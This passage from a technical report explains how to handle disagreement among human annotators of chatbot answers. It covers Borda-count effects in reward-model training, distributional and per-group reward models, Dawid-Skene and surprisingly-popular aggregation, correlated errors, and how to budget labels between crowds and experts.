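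An annotator whose ratings vary within a theme may be judging carefully. The prompts range by design from harmless to dangerous, so someone who judges each on its details will look less consistent than someone who marks everything about a sensitive topic as harmful. Verdicts on borderline prompts also change easily. According to the appendix, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the consistent half judged, and on 11 when only the inconsistent half did. Those are 11% and 7% of the 150 prompts, so the 18.6% presumably combines them or uses a smaller set of prompts. The experiment doesn't show that the new verdicts were better, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such filtering improves reward models.

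Filtering may remove people with unusual but real views. The excluded half was more lenient, and if that leniency was sincere, the filter discarded a real opinion as noise. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so the filter didn't single out an identifiable group. But people can share an opinion without sharing a background. Li and colleagues found that annotators' traits explained only about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, or 7% when they allowed traits to interact. A check for lost demographic groups would therefore miss most lost opinions.

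A fairer filter checks whether each annotator gives the same answer when a question is repeated. Someone who holds a rare view will usually repeat it, while someone without a view often won't. Aroyo and Welty instead rejected workers who consistently disagreed with the crowd only if those workers also lacked like-minded colleagues. They first set aside the least clear sentences so that workers weren't penalized for being assigned many of them. This protects small groups who share a view, but only repeated questions can protect someone who is alone in holding one.

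### Finding the cause of a disagreement

A developer can combine these tests, starting with the cheapest, which is to ask the same person again after enough other items that they won't remember their answer. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest at least 20. In their example, repeating 5% of a 10,000-label job at 50 cents a label adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. If Ruth now chooses A, her first label was probably a slip, and the developer can discard it or collect another. If many people change their answers to an item, it probably isn't measuring a preference, and more labels will only give a precise average of arbitrary numbers. Repeating the item on another day also helps separate opinions from passing states such as the strain that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe.

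The next step is to reword the question and see whether the labels change. The new version has to ask for the same thing, so "gain unauthorized access to a computer system" can replace "hack a computer", but "accurate and complete", which adds a requirement, cannot replace "accurate". If the labels change with the wording, a reward model trained on them will learn the effect of the wording too. The developer should then rewrite the question or spread the labels over several versions of it, since hiring more people to answer the original will reproduce the effect.

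The next step is to swap the positions of the two answers and ask Paul to choose again. If he picks the right-hand answer both times, his labels don't show a preference for either answer. If he picks the long answer both times, he has a stable habit, though it may be a bad one.

Paul and Dina will both pass every test so far, so only their reasons can separate them. Paul says he chose B because it is thorough. If he switches to A when the developer shows him the correct date, his label was a factual mistake that others like him would repeat, and the remedy is to give every annotator the date. Dina already knows the date and still calls a tie, so her label reflects how she weighs an error against useful background. People can invent reasons afterwards, so a label that changes when the annotator learns the facts is better evidence than the annotator's explanation.

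Annotators' reasons can also show that they were answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each of them will label consistently if asked again. The developer should split the question into parts before deciding that these annotators have different values.

Forcing people to choose between two acceptable answers can also create disagreement. Asked when Malaysia became independent, one person may choose 1957, when Malaya did, and another 1963, when Malaysia was formed. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead had people in Malaysia accept or reject each of three answers separately, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, more than one answer had majority approval. But this is weak evidence of shared views, because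 participants accepted about 65% of all answers. Had they accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one majority-approved answer.

Finally, the developer can compare labels across groups of annotators. Kraus and Kroll expect people from different places and backgrounds to disagree about whether "Bless them!" makes a sentence religious speech. A split between such groups suggests that the disagreement isn't just carelessness, but the groups may differ in what they know or how they understand a word, so the developer still needs to know their reasons. The lack of a split proves little, because annotators' traits only weakly predicted their harm ratings in *PluriHarms*.

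If annotators each give the same label when asked again, know the same facts and understand the question the same way, but still disagree, the developer should treat this as a real difference of opinion. More labelling will not show which side is correct.

### What averaging does to real differences

Suppose that 60% of annotators rank answer A above B and B above C, while the other 40% rank B above C and C above A. A 60% majority then prefers A to both B and C, and everyone prefers B to C.

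A reward model learns from a pool of comparisons that leaves out who made each one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard training on such a pool ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by how often they win an average comparison:

A: (0.60 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.60

B: (0.40 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.70

C: (0.40 + 0.00) / 2 = 0.20

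B ranks first, even though 60% of annotators prefer A to B, because its unanimous wins over C raise its score above A's. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, training settles only when each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins, and no set of three scores can reproduce all three pairwise results. The best fit gives A about 1.24, B about 1.55 and C zero, which implies that only 42% of annotators prefer A to B.

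More labels will not correct this, because the proof assumes unlimited data. The result does depend on which answers are compared. If the developer removes C, A wins by 60 to 40, although nobody preferred C to B. Annotators can also gain by lying. If the 60% falsely rank C above B, the win rates become 0.60 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.40 for B, so A, their favourite, wins.

B may still be a reasonable choice because it is everyone's first or second preference, whereas A is the last choice of 40%. But the developer adopted this compromise without deliberately choosing it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a general feature of training on comparisons, and adds a complication that Dai and Fleisig raised. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but a chatbot can produce endless answers, and the comparisons change as the model does. The Borda result also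 assumes that every pair is equally likely to come up. Real data collection doesn't guarantee this, so the winner may also depend on which pairs the developer happened to show annotators.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-advice chatbot learns from mostly well-off students, who would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for students from low-income families. Suppose the information is worth 20 points to 20% of students and annoys the other 80%, who lose one point each. Providing it gains an average of 3.2 points per student (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1), but 80% of comparisons favor leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover these averages from comparisons alone. The developer needs another kind of label, such as a rating of how much each answer matters to the person.

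### Ways of keeping the differences

One remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range indicates that people are likely to disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models could distinguish pairs of answers that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. Given one of each from MultiPref, standard models identified the disputed pair about 45% of the time, which is worse than chance. A model that predicted a mean and a spread was just as good at predicting which answer annotators preferred, and it identified the disputed pair about 62% of the time, though it still missed many disagreements.

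Using Anthropic data in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard model scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 25.1% of cases. Scoring each answer by the pessimistic end of its predicted range cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. This caution makes sense for dangerous requests, but applying it to every request would let the harshest critics of an answer decide. The range also includes slips and non-attitudes unless the developer has removed them first.

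Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes the choice of judges explicit. The system learns to predict each annotator's label, and the developer then decides which people or groups should settle a question and in what proportions (Coyne, 2026, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*). For the three answers above, a simulated jury that mirrors the annotators would choose A over B by majority vote, while one drawn mostly from the smaller camp would choose B. The developer needs to know who gave each label and have enough labels from each person to predict the rest. Predictions based mainly on jurors' demographics will often be wrong.

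Training a separate reward model for each group recovers both rankings in the example. This works well if users can receive different versions of the chatbot, but otherwise the developer still has to combine the scores. A majority vote weighted by group size gives A, while protecting whichever group would be worst off gives B, since A is the smaller group's last choice. The main drawback is that each model has less training data. Dividing 10,000 comparisons equally among five groups leaves 2,000 for each, and real groups are rarely equal, so the smallest gets the least reliable model. The developer also has to know which group each person belongs to. Li and colleagues found that adapting safety models to individual annotators improved predictions of their harm ratings. That approach avoids defining groups but requires many labels from each person.

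### Stand-ins, witnesses and representatives

A developer can't use any of these methods to determine whether Dina's opinion should count. Coyne argues that this depends on why the developer asked her, and distinguishes three roles an annotator can have.

An annotator may stand in for the developer, judging items as the developer would if it had the time. Coyne calls this extension. The project lead can overrule an annotator in this role, because the annotator's task was to predict the lead's verdict. It also makes sense to check these annotators against the developer's own reference labels and remove those whose labels often differ.

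An annotator may instead be a witness, whose label is evidence about something outside the developer's control. If that is a fact, such as the year Ramaphosa took office, the developer should look for knowledgeable people and aim for high agreement, since it can expect them to agree. If it is what a community thinks, such as whether its members find a word offensive, the developer needs a representative sample and should keep the full spread of answers rather than aim for high agreement, because the spread is what the developer set out to measure.

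Annotators may also have authority, as members of a small legislature whose decisions bind the developer. Their decisions then count because of who they are, not because they are right. Coyne thinks that a lone annotator has no such authority. A group could have it if it were a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agreed to abide by its decisions. Most annotation projects meet neither condition, so a company that calls its annotators' choices a public mandate is usually overclaiming. Coyne warns that such claims can shift responsibility away from the company while it keeps control of the results.

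Developers often mix these roles without noticing. OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they selected annotators partly for agreeing with them, which made the annotators stand-ins for the researchers. But the instructions asked for outputs that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standards. Some annotators may have guessed what OpenAI wanted while others gave their own opinions, and Coyne suggests that such confusion may partly explain low agreement. If so, telling annotators whose standards to apply would reduce disagreement without suppressing anyone's views.

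Coyne recommends choosing the annotators' role separately for each quality of an answer. A developer can use annotators as stand-ins for its own judgment on a chatbot's tone, since no fact settles it and the product is the developer's own. It needs witnesses to the facts when the question is the dose of a medicine, and witnesses to community standards when the question is whether song lyrics are offensive. Coyne favours giving representatives the authority to decide whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy. Annotators in *Safe RLHF* agreed more when they answered separate questions, which suggests that choosing roles this way is practical.

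The developer still has to combine the separate scores into one before using them to train a chatbot. Witnesses can establish that answer B gives the wrong year, and stand-ins can say whether its extra paragraph of background suits the product, but someone has to decide how much background makes up for one wrong date. Coyne doesn't say how to make that tradeoff, and notes that the developer must again choose whether stand-ins, witnesses or representatives should decide it.

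## Combining several people's labels into one answer

Whether answer B gives the wrong year is a factual question, so annotators who disagree about it can't all be right. The developer wants to recover the right answer from several imperfect labels. The simplest way is to count votes. Other methods estimate how reliable each annotator is, sometimes without any reference labels, and give more weight to the more reliable ones. All these methods work well when annotators make mistakes on different items, but they can fail badly when the mistakes overlap.

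### The arithmetic of majority vote

Suppose three annotators each have a 70% chance of labelling an item correctly, independently of one another. All three are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right about 78% of the time. The same calculation works for other panels:

| Chance that one annotator is right | Three votes | Five votes | Nine votes |
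|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 90% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% |
| 55% | 57% | 59% | 62% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% |

When annotators are only slightly more accurate than a coin flip, a reliable majority vote takes a very large panel. The expected lead of right votes over wrong ones grows in proportion to the number of votes, n, while the lead's random variation grows only with √n. At 55% accuracy, the expected lead is 0.1 × n and its standard deviation is about √n. For the majority to be right 90% of the time, the expected lead has to be about 1.28 standard deviations, which takes about 160 votes. At 40% accuracy, as with the long, confident answers that six annotators in ten misjudge, adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

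Even-numbered panels waste a label. If a coin toss breaks ties, four votes are exactly as accurate as three.

The accuracy in the table is the chance of getting a particular item right. A project's average can hide large differences between items. If annotators are right 60% of the time on every item, nine votes raise accuracy to 73%. But they might be right 90% of the time on three fifths of the items and 15% of the time on the rest, which also averages 60%. Nine votes then get almost all of the first group right and more than 99% of the second group wrong, so accuracy stays at 60%.

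Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found this pattern among art professionals who estimated the prices of twentieth-century artworks. The average professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each professional sensibly assumed that expensive works are rare, and that shared assumption was counted once for every person who voted on it.

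### How many non-experts match one expert

In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008), Snow, O'Connor and colleagues tested whether combined labels from non-experts could replace an expert's. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to repeat five language labelling tasks that experts had already done. Ten workers labelled each item.

| Task | Items | Ten workers combined | Comparison |
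|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the emotions in a news headline | 100 headlines, seven scales | Correlation of 0.69 with experts | 0.60 for a single expert |
| Rate how similar two words are | 30 pairs | Correlation of 0.952 with published ratings | 0.958 in an earlier study |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 800 pairs | 89.7% correct | Experts agreed on 91% to 96% |
| Decide which of two events came first | 462 pairs | 94% correct | No expert figure |
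| Choose the meaning of "president" | 177 passages | 99.4% correct | 98% for the best software |

On the last task, the workers voted against the reference label only once, by nine to one. That label was wrong, because an expert had marked "the Egyptian president" as the head of a company.

For the headlines, Snow and colleagues calculated how many workers were needed to match one expert, measured by correlation with the other experts. The average was four, but the number varied by emotion. Two workers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, while joy took seven and surprise took nine. Even ten were not enough for fear, where the workers' correlation was 0.689 and the expert's was 0.711.

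Four non-experts can match one expert without knowing as much, because averaging reduces the random error in their ratings, while the single expert's ratings keep all of theirs. A fairer comparison would be between ten workers and an average of several experts. The researchers also chose tasks that they thought non-experts could learn easily. Most people can tell which of two events came first, so their mistakes are largely slips, which voting removes. The four-to-one ratio is weak evidence about tasks such as checking a summary of a tax ruling, where most non-experts may lean towards the same wrong answer.

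### Giving better annotators more weight

Equal votes waste information when some annotators are better than others. If the developer knows that an annotator is right with probability a, and mistakes are independent, the best weight for that annotator's vote on a two-way question is:

weight = log(a / (1 − a))

With natural logarithms, an annotator who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one who guesses gets zero. It takes six annotators at 60% to outvote one at 90%. An annotator who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote for one answer counts as evidence for the other.

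Snow and colleagues estimated such weights by scoring workers on items with known answers, letting each worker's error rate vary by label. Weighting votes this way raised accuracy over equal votes by an average of 4.0 percentage points on the sentence task and 3.4 points on the event-ordering task.

The potential gain is much larger when many annotators aren't trying. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, analyse a crowd in which some workers are always right and the rest guess. If 30% are always right and ten random workers label each item, a majority vote gets about 17% of items wrong. Someone with the same labels who also knew which workers were guessing would ignore those workers. They would be wrong only when all ten were guessing and a coin toss then came up wrong, which happens on 1.4% of items (0.5 × 0.7¹⁰).

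### Estimating skill without known answers

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate annotators' error rates when nobody knows the true labels. Either the error rates or the true labels would be easy to estimate if the other were known. The method therefore starts with a guess at the true labels, uses it to estimate each annotator's error rates, and then uses those rates to update the guess. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

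In the model, every item has one true label, which nobody observes. Each possible label has a prevalence, the share of items for which it is true. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table of how likely they are to choose each label, given the true one. A matrix is more informative than a single accuracy rate because it shows whether an annotator tends to miss errors or to flag answers that are fine.

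Imagine that Ruth, Paul and Dina check ten chatbot answers for factual errors:

| Answer | Ruth | Paul | Dina | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | error | error | error | error |
| 2, 3 and 4 | error | fine | error | error |
| 5 | fine | error | error | error |
| 6 and 7 | fine | fine | fine | fine |
| 8 and 9 | error | fine | fine | fine |
| 10 | fine | fine | error | fine |

The majority labels serve as the first guess. On that guess five answers contain an error and five don't, so the prevalence of errors is 50%. Comparing each annotator with the majority gives the first confusion matrices:

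| Annotator | Says "error" when there is one | Says "error" when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Paul | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Dina | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The second step recalculates the probability that each answer contains an error. On answer 10, Ruth and Paul said "fine" and Dina said "error". For each possible truth, the method multiplies its prevalence by the probability that each annotator would have given the label they did:

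If answer 10 has an error: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.06

If answer 10 is fine: 0.5 × 0.6 × 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.06

The two results are equal, so there is a 50% chance of an error even though the vote was two to one for "fine". Paul's "fine" is weak evidence because he says it about most answers, and Ruth's labels are erratic.

In the next round, the method scores the annotators again, weighting each answer by its new probabilities, so answer 10 counts as half an error and half fine. Dina's record improves slightly, and the probability of an error in answer 10 rises to 66%. Further rounds push it towards 100%. The result follows the most careful annotator, Dina, over the majority. This was possible because Ruth and Paul mostly made their mistakes on different answers. Where they differed, Dina's vote decided the majority, so the method rated her as reliable.

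But ten answers are far too few to justify certainty. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020) note in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* that this procedure often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which are rarely plausible. Their software makes the estimates less extreme by starting as if each annotator had already rated eight items of each true label, getting about 60% of them correct.

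The method also needs at least three annotators or some outside information, because when there are only two and they disagree, their labels don't show which one is wrong. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method to combine labels from two language models, and began with 400 human labels to anchor the estimates.

### The anaesthetists

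Dawid and Skene illustrated the method with medical data, which Pullin and colleagues have reanalysed. Five anaesthetists rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale, using a standard form for each patient. One of them rated all the forms three times, several weeks apart, so each patient had seven ratings.

The estimated confusion matrices show that the anaesthetists had different standards. One of them gave a 3 to about 31% of the patients whose true category was 2, while the anaesthetist who rated everyone three times gave a 3 to only about 7% of them. A 3 from the first anaesthetist is therefore weaker evidence for category 3, so the model gives it less weight. A majority vote would count both anaesthetists' ratings equally.

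The model placed 40 of the 45 patients in a category with near certainty. One of the other five had four ratings of 2 and three ratings of 1. This patient's probability of belonging in category 2 was 62% when Pullin and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in the anaesthetists' error rates, and 98% when they used only the single best estimate of those rates. The first calculation is better for a developer choosing which items to send back for more labels, because the second understates the uncertainty.

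Nobody had an independent record of the patients' true categories, so these probabilities measure the model's confidence rather than its accuracy. All seven ratings of a patient came from the same form, so every anaesthetist would have missed anything the form left out. The model also treats one person's three ratings as separate evidence, although someone who misreads a form once may well misread it the same way again.

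### Harder items and guarantees

In Dawid and Skene's model, an annotator is equally likely to mislabel every item with the same true label. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, let items differ in difficulty:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

Here α is the annotator's skill and β is how easy the item is. An annotator with a skill of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1, and 62% of the time when β is 0.25. A skill of zero means guessing. A negative skill means the annotator tends to give the wrong label, perhaps after misreading the instructions, so the model reverses their votes.

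In a simulation with 50 annotators and 1,000 images, half of them hard, this model mislabelled 4.5% of the images, compared with 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's model and 11.2% for majority vote. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad annotators as 25 to 1, but majority vote would then almost never be wrong, because each good annotator was right at least 95% of the time. The ratio was presumably reversed, in which case the simulation tested whether the models could find two good annotators among 48 others who were nearly guessing on the hard images.

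The gain was smaller with real people. Mechanical Turk workers judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment, which depends on a muscle around the eyes. The model matched the labels of two certified experts on 78.12% of the photographs and majority vote matched them on 71.88%, a difference of ten photographs. Each photograph had about 22 labels, so a shortage of labels probably didn't cause the remaining errors.

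In this model, difficulty only moves annotators' accuracy towards 50%, so anyone with positive skill is right at least half the time, even on the hardest item. The model therefore can't represent an item that misleads competent people, such as Paul's polished answer with the wrong date.

Karger and colleagues studied how the number of labels a developer needs depends on the crowd's quality, q, which is the average of (2 × accuracy − 1)² across annotators. Someone who guesses contributes 0, someone who is right 70% of the time contributes 0.16, and someone who is always right contributes 1. Their method assigns items to annotators at random, with a fixed number of annotators per item and items per annotator, so that each person overlaps with many others. It then repeatedly compares annotators to decide how much weight each vote gets. In the worst case, the number of labels needed for a given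 error rate grows with 1/q for this method and with 1/q² for majority vote. If q falls by half, the developer needs twice as many labels with this method and four times as many with majority vote. Karger and colleagues proved that no other method can improve on theirs by more than a constant factor for every crowd.

Annotators also have to label enough of the same items for comparisons between them to be informative. In a test with 28 Mechanical Turk workers who compared colours, the method beat majority vote only when each item had about eight or more labels, which is more than many projects collect.

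The guarantee assumes that all items are equally hard and that the developer can't pick out good workers and use them again. In *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, Khetan and Oh (2016) found that when items vary in difficulty, assigning more annotators to the harder ones saves a significant number of labels.

It is impossible to tell from the labels alone whether a crowd is mostly right or mostly wrong. If every true label were the opposite, and every annotator who seemed 80% accurate were really 20% accurate, the same labels would be just as probable. Karger and colleagues therefore assume that annotators are right more often than not on average. They add that this holds automatically if the right answer is defined as whatever most of the crowd would say, and Khetan and Oh adopt that definition. Under this definition, an optimal method is guaranteed to find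 the crowd's opinion with as few labels as possible, but that opinion can be wrong, as physicists' belief in the aether was in 1880.

### When annotators make the same mistakes

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that each annotator behaves the same way throughout and that annotators' errors are independent once the true label is fixed (*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, 2021). The students who labelled Setswana tweets probably broke the first assumption, since their agreement fell from batch to batch. Breaking the second does more damage, because it affects how much information every additional label adds.

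The design effect that reduced 1,000 annotators to 48 also applies to several labels on one item. If every pair of errors has a correlation of r, then:

effective number of labels = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

At a correlation of r = 0.2, ten labels are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 4.8. Adding more labels never raises this above five, because the formula approaches 1/r as the number of labels grows.

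The formula is exact for averages and approximate for votes. Errors become correlated when people are more likely to get some items wrong than others. Suppose annotators are right 70% of the time on average, but their accuracy varies enough between items to produce a correlation of 0.2. If that variation follows a beta distribution, a common choice for modelling proportions, a majority of nine votes is right about 78% of the time, which is about as accurate as three independent votes. With unlimited votes, accuracy reaches only about 82%, because most people are wrong about the remaining 18% of items.

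More sophisticated aggregation can make this worse. Suppose Dina and four other annotators check 100 answers for factual errors. Sixty are short and half of these contain an error, but everyone labels all sixty correctly. The other forty are long and polished, and all contain an error. Dina catches every one, while the other four share Paul's habit and mark all forty "fine".

In an example with five annotators, Dina is always right, while the other four all give the same labels and are right 60% of the time. Starting from the majority labels, Dawid and Skene's method estimates that the other four are always right and Dina is right 60% of the time. Further rounds don't change these estimates, because they fit the four annotators' labels perfectly. A developer who used the estimates to choose which annotators to keep would dismiss Dina, the only reliable one.

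A better starting point wouldn't solve the problem. If Dina is wrong, only she made forty mistakes, but if she is right, four annotators all made mistakes on the same forty answers. The model doesn't include a common cause for these mistakes, so it treats the overlap as coincidence. It calculates that the observed labels are about 10⁶² times more probable if Dina is wrong than if she is right. Each additional annotator with Paul's habit increases that ratio.

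Reference labels help less than one might expect. Suppose the project lead supplies them for twenty of the polished answers and fixes them in the model. The model now estimates that the four annotators miss about 42% of errors. But it still treats their approvals of each remaining polished answer as four independent checks, so it estimates only about an 8% chance that the answer contains an error. Estimating a separate confusion matrix for long answers would correct this, because the reference labels would show that the four annotators approve long answers whether or not they contain errors. But the developer would first have to suspect that length misleads the annotators.

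### Asking annotators to predict the vote

Prelec and colleagues proposed a method that can select a knowledgeable minority's answer to a single question, without any record of who has been right before. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give it. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, meaning the one that is more popular than people predicted.

The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people say yes because Philadelphia is a large and historically important city. People who say yes expect almost everyone to agree, while people who say no usually expect to be in the minority. Both groups therefore predict a high share of yes votes, and the actual share is lower than the average prediction. Since "no" gets more votes than predicted, the method selects it. Weighting votes by confidence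 doesn't help here, because the people who are wrong are about as confident as those who are right.

Suppose that 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. People who know these figures, but not whether Philadelphia is the capital, will predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. Since Philadelphia is not the capital, the actual yes vote will be close to 60%. This is lower than predicted, so "no" is surprisingly popular. Prelec and colleagues prove that if respondents reason this way, the method selects the best answer given the available evidence.

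The same method could select Dina's correct label even when she is outvoted. Suppose four annotators label a polished answer "fine" and predict that 95% of people will agree. Dina labels it "error" but knows the mistake is easy to miss, so she predicts that 80% will say "fine". On average, the five predict that 92% will say "fine", but only 80% do. The method therefore picks "error", because that label is more common than predicted.

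Across 490 two-way questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. For the artworks, it lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%, which offset the professionals' caution. It reduced errors by 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, the one study that used Mechanical Turk workers. On 81% of the general knowledge questions, people predicted that the votes would split almost evenly, so the method could rarely overrule the majority. Paid annotators who find the prediction difficult, or don't bother with it, may well predict near-even splits too.

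The method also depends on the minority knowing that it is a minority. If Dina assumes the mistake is obvious and predicts that only 10% will say "fine", the average prediction falls to 78%. "Fine" is then surprisingly popular at 80%, so the method picks it and misses the error. Small panels are also a problem, because with five annotators each vote changes the result by 20 percentage points, more than the 12-point gap that made Dina's answer win. If nobody on the panel notices the error, the method can't detect it.

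The method also cannot distinguish an expert who knows that most people are wrong from someone who mistakenly believes this. If the polished answer were correct and Dina had relied on a bad source, all five labels and predictions could be the same, and the method would overturn a correct majority.

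## Deciding how many labels to buy, and from whom

Once a developer knows how it will combine labels, it can spend a fixed budget on several labels for each item, one label for each of many more items, or fewer labels from experts. The best choice depends on what a label costs, how often annotators are right, and whether the labels will train a model or test one.

### What a label costs

Annotators' pay varies widely. In October 2026 recruiters advertised $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg. Most work pays much less. On 5 December 2026, live listings on the job board AITraining.jobs had a median advertised rate of $50 an hour across 49 platforms (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, 2026). The median for judging code was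 $60 (*AI Training Coding Jobs*, 2026).

Advertised rates can differ from what annotators earn, and they exclude any margin the platform charges the developer. They are also a poor guide to skill. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* gives a median of $300 an hour at one platform and $24 at another.

The price of a label also depends on how long it takes to produce. Developers rarely publish how long a careful judgment takes, so the times below are rough estimates, assuming that people read 240 words a minute, spend five minutes checking each factual claim, and review 400 lines of code an hour.

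| Item | Work involved | Time | Cost at the advertised median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two short answers | Read 409 words, check one claim | 7 minutes | $6 |
| Two long reports | Read 10,000 words, check ten claims | 1.5 hours | $76 |
| A large code change | Read 2,000 lines | 5 hours | $300 |

The short answers are as long as the two about gold and silver gifts that Zhang and colleagues described. At $50 an hour, $1 buys 72 seconds of an annotator's time, which isn't enough to read both. A developer should time a small pilot before setting a price, because annotators who are paid for less time than the task needs will probably skip the checking.

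### One budget, worked through

Suppose that ordinary annotators are right 70% of the time and cost $1 a label, while an expert is right 90% of the time and costs $15. These figures are assumptions. Nine independent ordinary votes are also right about 90% of the time, so they match the expert for $9. The number of votes needed rises steeply if the annotators are less accurate:

| Accuracy of ordinary annotators | Votes needed to match the expert | Cost per item | Items for $9,000 |
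|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 9 | $9 | 1,000 |
| 60% | about 40 | $40 | 225 |
| 55% | about 160 | $160 | 56 |
| 50% | no number is enough | – | 0 |

The expert could label 600 items for the same $9,000. The two options break even when ordinary annotators are right about 66% of the time, because 15 of their votes then match the expert's accuracy and cost the same $15. A developer therefore needs to know the annotators' accuracy quite precisely. Even 500 labels on items with known answers leave a standard error of two percentage points, and those items must be as hard as the ones the annotators will actually label.

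The calculation also assumes that annotators' errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, as in the earlier example, the accuracy of ordinary annotators' combined votes never exceeds about 82%, however many votes the developer buys, so the developer needs the expert.

The assumed prices also favour the crowd. If everyone takes the same time over an item, label prices are proportional to hourly rates. A ratio of 15 to 1 then means something like $150 an hour against $10, the highest and lowest rates that Fortune (2026) found in listings from the staffing company Mercor. If ordinary annotators earned the $50 median instead, an expert label at $150 an hour would cost only three times as much as one of theirs, and nine ordinary votes would cost three times as much as the expert's.

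Adding weaker annotators can also make a panel's majority vote less accurate than its best member. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) gives a formula for three annotators of different accuracy. If they are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, their majority is right 78.8% of the time, so the developer would do better to pay only the most accurate one.

### More labels or more items for training

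A developer that is training a model may not need every label to be reliable. With 900 ordinary labels, it could label 900 items once with 70% accuracy, or label 300 items three times and take the majority vote, with 78% accuracy. Training on many items also offsets some label errors, as voting does, because a model can learn the pattern that most labels on similar items share.

How useful repeated labels are depends on the model. *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)* (Lin, Mausam and Weld, 2014) gives the example of a model that learns from people's ages who counts as a senior citizen. If the model can only choose a single cut-off age, a few wrong labels barely move the cut-off, and more examples near 65 help place it. If it can treat every age separately, it will memorise the wrong labels, so repeated labels are more useful.

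Whether to repeat labels also depends on the budget. In simulations with annotators who were right 75% of the time, Lin and colleagues found that repeated labels produced the better model up to a budget of about 60,000 labels, after which single labels did. With annotators who were right 55% of the time, single labels became better at about 4,000. Repetition lost its advantage sooner with the worse annotators because voting helps most when accuracy is moderate. Taking the majority of three votes raises accuracy from 75% to 84%, but from 55% only to about 57%, a small gain for labeling two thirds fewer items.

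Sheng and colleagues also found that the choice between relabelling existing items and labelling new ones depends on how many items the developer already has. They trained models on 12 public datasets, changing some labels at random to imitate mistakes. On a mushroom dataset, buying more labels for the same items worked better when there were 100 items with labels that were 60% accurate. Labelling new items worked better when there were 50 items with labels that were 80% accurate, because 50 items are too few to learn from even with clean labels.

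These comparisons treat unlabelled items as free. When each new item instead cost three times as much as a label and annotators were right 60% of the time, five labels per item beat one on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the twelfth. A pair of chatbot answers costs almost nothing to produce, but a question that takes a lawyer an hour to write may cost more than several labels.

*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) makes the best case for buying one label per item. Its method trains a model on the labels, estimates each annotator's reliability by comparing their labels with the model's predictions, and then retrains the model using these estimates. Dawid and Skene's method can't estimate reliability with one label per item, because every annotator then matches the majority perfectly.

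Giving every item a second label halves the number of items a budget can cover. In Khetan and colleagues' analysis, this raises the upper bound on the model's excess error by a factor of √2, unless the cleaner labels make up for it. When annotators are right at least 82.5% of the time, the cleaner labels can't make up for it, so single labels are best. In the experiments, single labels also worked best at much lower accuracy. This also held for real annotators who had marked the objects in photographs, where a budget of 35,000 labels worked best with one label per photograph.

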